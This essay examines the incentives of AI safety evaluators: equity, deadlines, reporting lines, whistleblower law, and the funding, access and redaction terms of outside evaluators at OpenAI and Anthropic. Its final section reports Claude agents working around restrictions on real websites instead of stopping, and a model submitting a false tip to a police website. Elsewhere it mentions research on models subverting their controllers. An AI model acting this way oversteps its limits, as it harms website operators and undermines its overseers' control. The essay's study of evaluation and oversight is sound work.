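Because OpenAI never carried out the threat, nobody can say how many people it silenced, and some may have had nothing critical to say. But a threat this large can work without being carried out, and it applies even to people who no longer receive a salary. OpenAI was also a private company, so employees could sell their shares only when it arranged a sale. The documents let it exclude people from those sales. Even with a flat salary, testers still have a financial stake if their wealth depends on their employer's goodwill.

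The simplest remedy is to pay testers in cash. Clymer and colleagues would bar red-team contractors from owning shares in the developer, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. Extending the rule to staff would be expensive. An evaluator who gave up $3 million in shares over four years would need another $750,000 a year in cash to earn as much as colleagues who build models. If the company didn't pay it, many of the best evaluators would switch to building models.

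### Deadlines

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Suppose testers take eight weeks on average to find a failure, and have the same chance of finding it in each week that they keep looking. They will find it within a week about 12% of the time and within six months about 96% of the time. If the model starts with a 30% chance of having a serious failure, a clean result after a week lowers that chance to about 27%, and a clean result after six months lowers it to about 2%. A tester with one week can't produce good evidence of safety under any pay scheme unless automation has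 made the search many times faster.

The shorter times show that a deadline can determine how thorough testing is, whatever the testers' motives. They don't prove that OpenAI tested its models less well, because the newspaper's report relied on unnamed sources and tests do get faster.

A deadline also puts pressure on evaluators not to ask for more time, because another week of testing would hold up hundreds of colleagues, some of whom have bonuses or shares that depend on the launch. A company can reduce this pressure by setting a minimum testing period that starts when the testers receive the final model. If the builders finish late, the launch is then delayed automatically and no evaluator has to request it.

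### Who the tester answers to

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It said OpenAI had given responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises the report and quotes OpenAI's reply to the site: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

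In both accounts, different people are in charge of different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The important detail for incentives is who writes an evaluator's performance review. An evaluator who reports to the head of safety can bring bad news without disrupting their own manager's launch, while one who reports to a product manager depends on someone with a deadline, even on a flat salary. OpenAI's statement describes the first arrangement, at least for the research leaders. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the next month suggests that bad news was still reaching people who could act on it.

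The Next Web gives a reasonable argument for dividing the work. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and specialists who sit with the engineers learn more about the models. The drawback is that nobody may consider all of a model's risks together. For example, a model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology might not worry either specialist much.

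Frequent reorganisation itself weakens promises of independence, because the manager who made them may soon have a different job. Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness for only about five months when he moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. By The Next Web's count, OpenAI had already dismantled two earlier safety groups, for superalignment and for AGI readiness. An evaluator deciding whether to write a damning report has to guess who will be protecting them in a year.

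### Losing the job

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said that a memo he had sent to board members about the company's weak security contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. Outsiders and most of his former colleagues can't tell which account is right. The colleagues know only that someone complained to the board and no longer works there, and that may make the next person more cautious about raising concerns, even if OpenAI's account is right.

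California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a role close to an evaluator's. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

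California's whistleblower protection helps someone who has found a danger much more than someone who thinks nobody looked hard enough. "We had one week and poor tools" does not clearly describe a specific and substantial danger, though it may be the most important thing an evaluator knows. The protection also covers employees but not outside contractors. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in Congress to protect contractors too. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

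Whistleblower laws can't make a manager promote an evaluator who delayed a launch, and an evaluator who gets a slightly smaller raise or duller assignments will find retaliation hard to prove. A fixed contract with a separate reporting line protects against this better than the right to sue, although the protection weakens towards the end of the contract. If the product side helps decide on renewal, the evaluator has a reason to please it in the final year.

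### What regulators ask about pay

Measure 8.3 of the EU code of practice commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives examples of what would indicate one. In one example, the company gives the staff who assess systemic risks incentives and enough independence to "encourage an unbiased assessment". Others include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

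The list ends with "and/or", so a signatory must promote the culture but doesn't have to adopt any particular pay scheme. A company that gave evaluators a launch bonus could point to its surveys and reporting channels instead. A regulator could reasonably ask how the bonus is compatible with an unbiased assessment, but the text doesn't forbid such bonuses. Signing the code is also voluntary.

Bank regulators are much more specific. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said banks should pay their risk and control staff independently of the business areas those staff oversee. EU law made this a requirement. Banks must judge control staff by how well they meet the objectives of their own function, and a board committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The European Banking Authority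 adds that most of a control employee's pay should be fixed.

Some evidence suggests that strong risk departments help. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), rated American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that rated higher before the crisis took fewer extreme risks and did better during it. But cautious banks may be the ones that choose to have strong risk departments, and the rating combined pay with several other features. The study measured how important a bank considered its risk officer and did not test whether flat pay made that officer more honest.

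The banking rule is also harder to apply at an AI company. A bank can use profits from its many other activities to pay the person who checks its bond traders. At a company that sells access to one family of models, nearly all the revenue depends on the models that the evaluator checks, so a bonus for the company's overall performance is almost a bonus for launching those models. To follow the rule, an AI company would have to exclude its evaluators from the company-wide bonus scheme as well as any product team's.

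### Who pays outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has no salary, shares or manager at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, much as accountants verify a company's finances. It warns that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on such information, usually through contracts the public rarely sees. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They know these contracts well, but their organisations might also get more work if auditing spread.

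The simplest way to avoid paying for a favourable report is to pay nothing. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. IT之家 reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

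Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment for its work judging OpenAI's tests, but it receives money from the industry indirectly. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and no AI developer gave it money directly. Nothing suggests that the donations have affected Transluce's findings, but readers can consider the possibility only because Transluce published the figures.

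Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

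Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it would depend less on an evaluation contract than a small non-profit would. But it also helps other companies deploy AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large customers. A damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales, which may be a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee.

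An evaluator that its client might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, whatever it charges for the evaluation. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that money isn't its only motive.

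Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend standard terms to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A central fund like Gujarat's would be one way to do this, especially if whoever ran it also chose the auditor.

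### Who sets the scope

Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the participants, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything more.

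The other evaluators also work within limits. METR is studying bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

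A narrow scope can be sensible, because evaluators may learn more from six weeks on one question than from six weeks of browsing a company's files, and every extra login is a security risk. But a company may choose the questions it expects to do well on. Transluce will partly address this by publishing what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions, though OpenAI can still refuse requests.

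At Anthropic, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Evaluators with this kind of access can work out what to ask about after they arrive. Those who work alongside the engineers for months will learn things that no document contains, but they may also find it harder to write that those engineers did a poor job.

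Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have had trouble staying independent, even though they have legal authority and a bank, unlike an AI company, can't ask them to leave. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its own request. He found that its examiners had often deferred too much to the banks, and that staff were afraid to speak up.

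### Who can hold back a report

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

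Three weeks after that announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on looser terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That is a serious reason in an assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research, but readers can't check whether each redaction served it. METR could still give its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

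Some of those conclusions were unwelcome. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the evidence differed from what the public had read. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR could read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

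The public statement was accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one. An outsider who saw only the public report couldn't have known that, and an employee who noticed it would have needed permission to say so. This is good evidence that outside evaluators with deep access can correct a company's account even when the company controls most of the details.

OpenAI's evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where some of the most worrying behaviour may appear first. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it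 or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors and governments | Employee-like access | No veto, but some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Details unsettled in September 2026 | Details unsettled in September 2026 |
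| METR at OpenAI | Donors and governments | One large training run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Donors, including AI staff | Selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies must be able to protect secrets. They suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. Redaction is then less useful for hiding bad news, because someone with authority over the company will still read it. This safeguard works better with a regulator than with a board whose members also want the launch to go ahead.

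### When continued access is the reward

An unpaid evaluator can still want to be invited back, because access to unreleased models brings publications, recruits, donations and influence. Suppose another year of access is worth $2 million to a non-profit, and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 75%. A milder report is then worth an expected $300,000 to the non-profit. This is a pass-based reward, even though it isn't written in any contract and the company may not know it is offering one.

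The same pressure can weaken evaluations even if no one softens a report. Suppose two honest evaluators, one careful and one cursory, each examine a series of models that each have a 30% chance of a serious failure. As in the earlier example, the careful evaluator reports a failure 24% of the time and the cursory one 6% of the time. If the company drops an evaluator after any bad report, the careful one has a 33% chance of being kept on after four models, and the cursory one has a 78% chance. After a few years, the company will mostly be working with evaluators who find few failures but sincerely believe in their methods.

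Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and because METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

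Outside evaluators can lose access to a company's models. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the British government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for a bad finding, but the refusal still shows evaluators that their access depends on the company's goodwill.

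METR's record is the best evidence on the other side. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said publicly that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access in October, which didn't stop METR from publishing another unwelcome finding. So criticism doesn't automatically end access. But METR is only one evaluator, and an unusually well-known one. Dropping it soon after praising it in public would have embarrassed Anthropic, while a smaller organisation could be dropped with little comment.

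Companies could weaken this reward by agreeing up front to give access to several models over several years, so that no single report puts much at risk. They could also let someone else choose the evaluator. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators. The pledge makes it harder for them to go without an evaluator, but a signatory that still picks its own can replace a strict one with a more lenient one without breaking the pledge.

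An evaluator that works with four companies can afford to lose one as a client. Evaluating them together also makes a company's withdrawal conspicuous. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Each company had to approve any disclosure of its non-public information, but METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. But companies also read the reports on each other, so an evaluator that is harsh with one may worry about its relationship with all four.

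### What a company gains by disclosing

A company has its own reasons to welcome or fear bad news, and its testers soon learn them. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

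Much of the reaction was hostile. TechCrunch said in its headline that Anthropic couldn't reliably control its AI agents. Fortune and The Business Times covered a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

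Public criticism of companies for being slow to notice and report incidents gives them a reason to monitor their models better, but criticism for having incidents to report gives them a reason to monitor less. Anthropic's rivals could see that it got several days of bad headlines after searching its own records and publishing what it found. Some of them may have had similar incidents and never looked for them. OpenAI certainly had some, and Сизов notes that new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August.

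Suppose disclosing an incident does 10 units of damage to a company's reputation, and getting caught hiding one does 40. A company that cares only about its reputation will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. But it can also avoid looking for incidents. If somebody else exposes one the company never noticed, the company looks careless but not dishonest, and the damage might be 20. The company will then search its records only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. Between 25% and 50%, it will disclose any incident it happens to find but will avoid looking for more.

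Testers on flat pay inside such a company would keep their salaries if they found an incident, but they would see that nobody wanted them to find one. Outside evaluators with access to the records can change the company's incentive to look, because they make an incident more likely to come out whether or not the company looks for it. Anthropic announced METR's access six days after its report, as part of a commitment it had made in September.

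A legal duty to report would give developers less choice about what to disclose. California's law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the term covers only grave events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A false tip on a police website almost certainly doesn't qualify, so Anthropic could have chosen not to disclose it.
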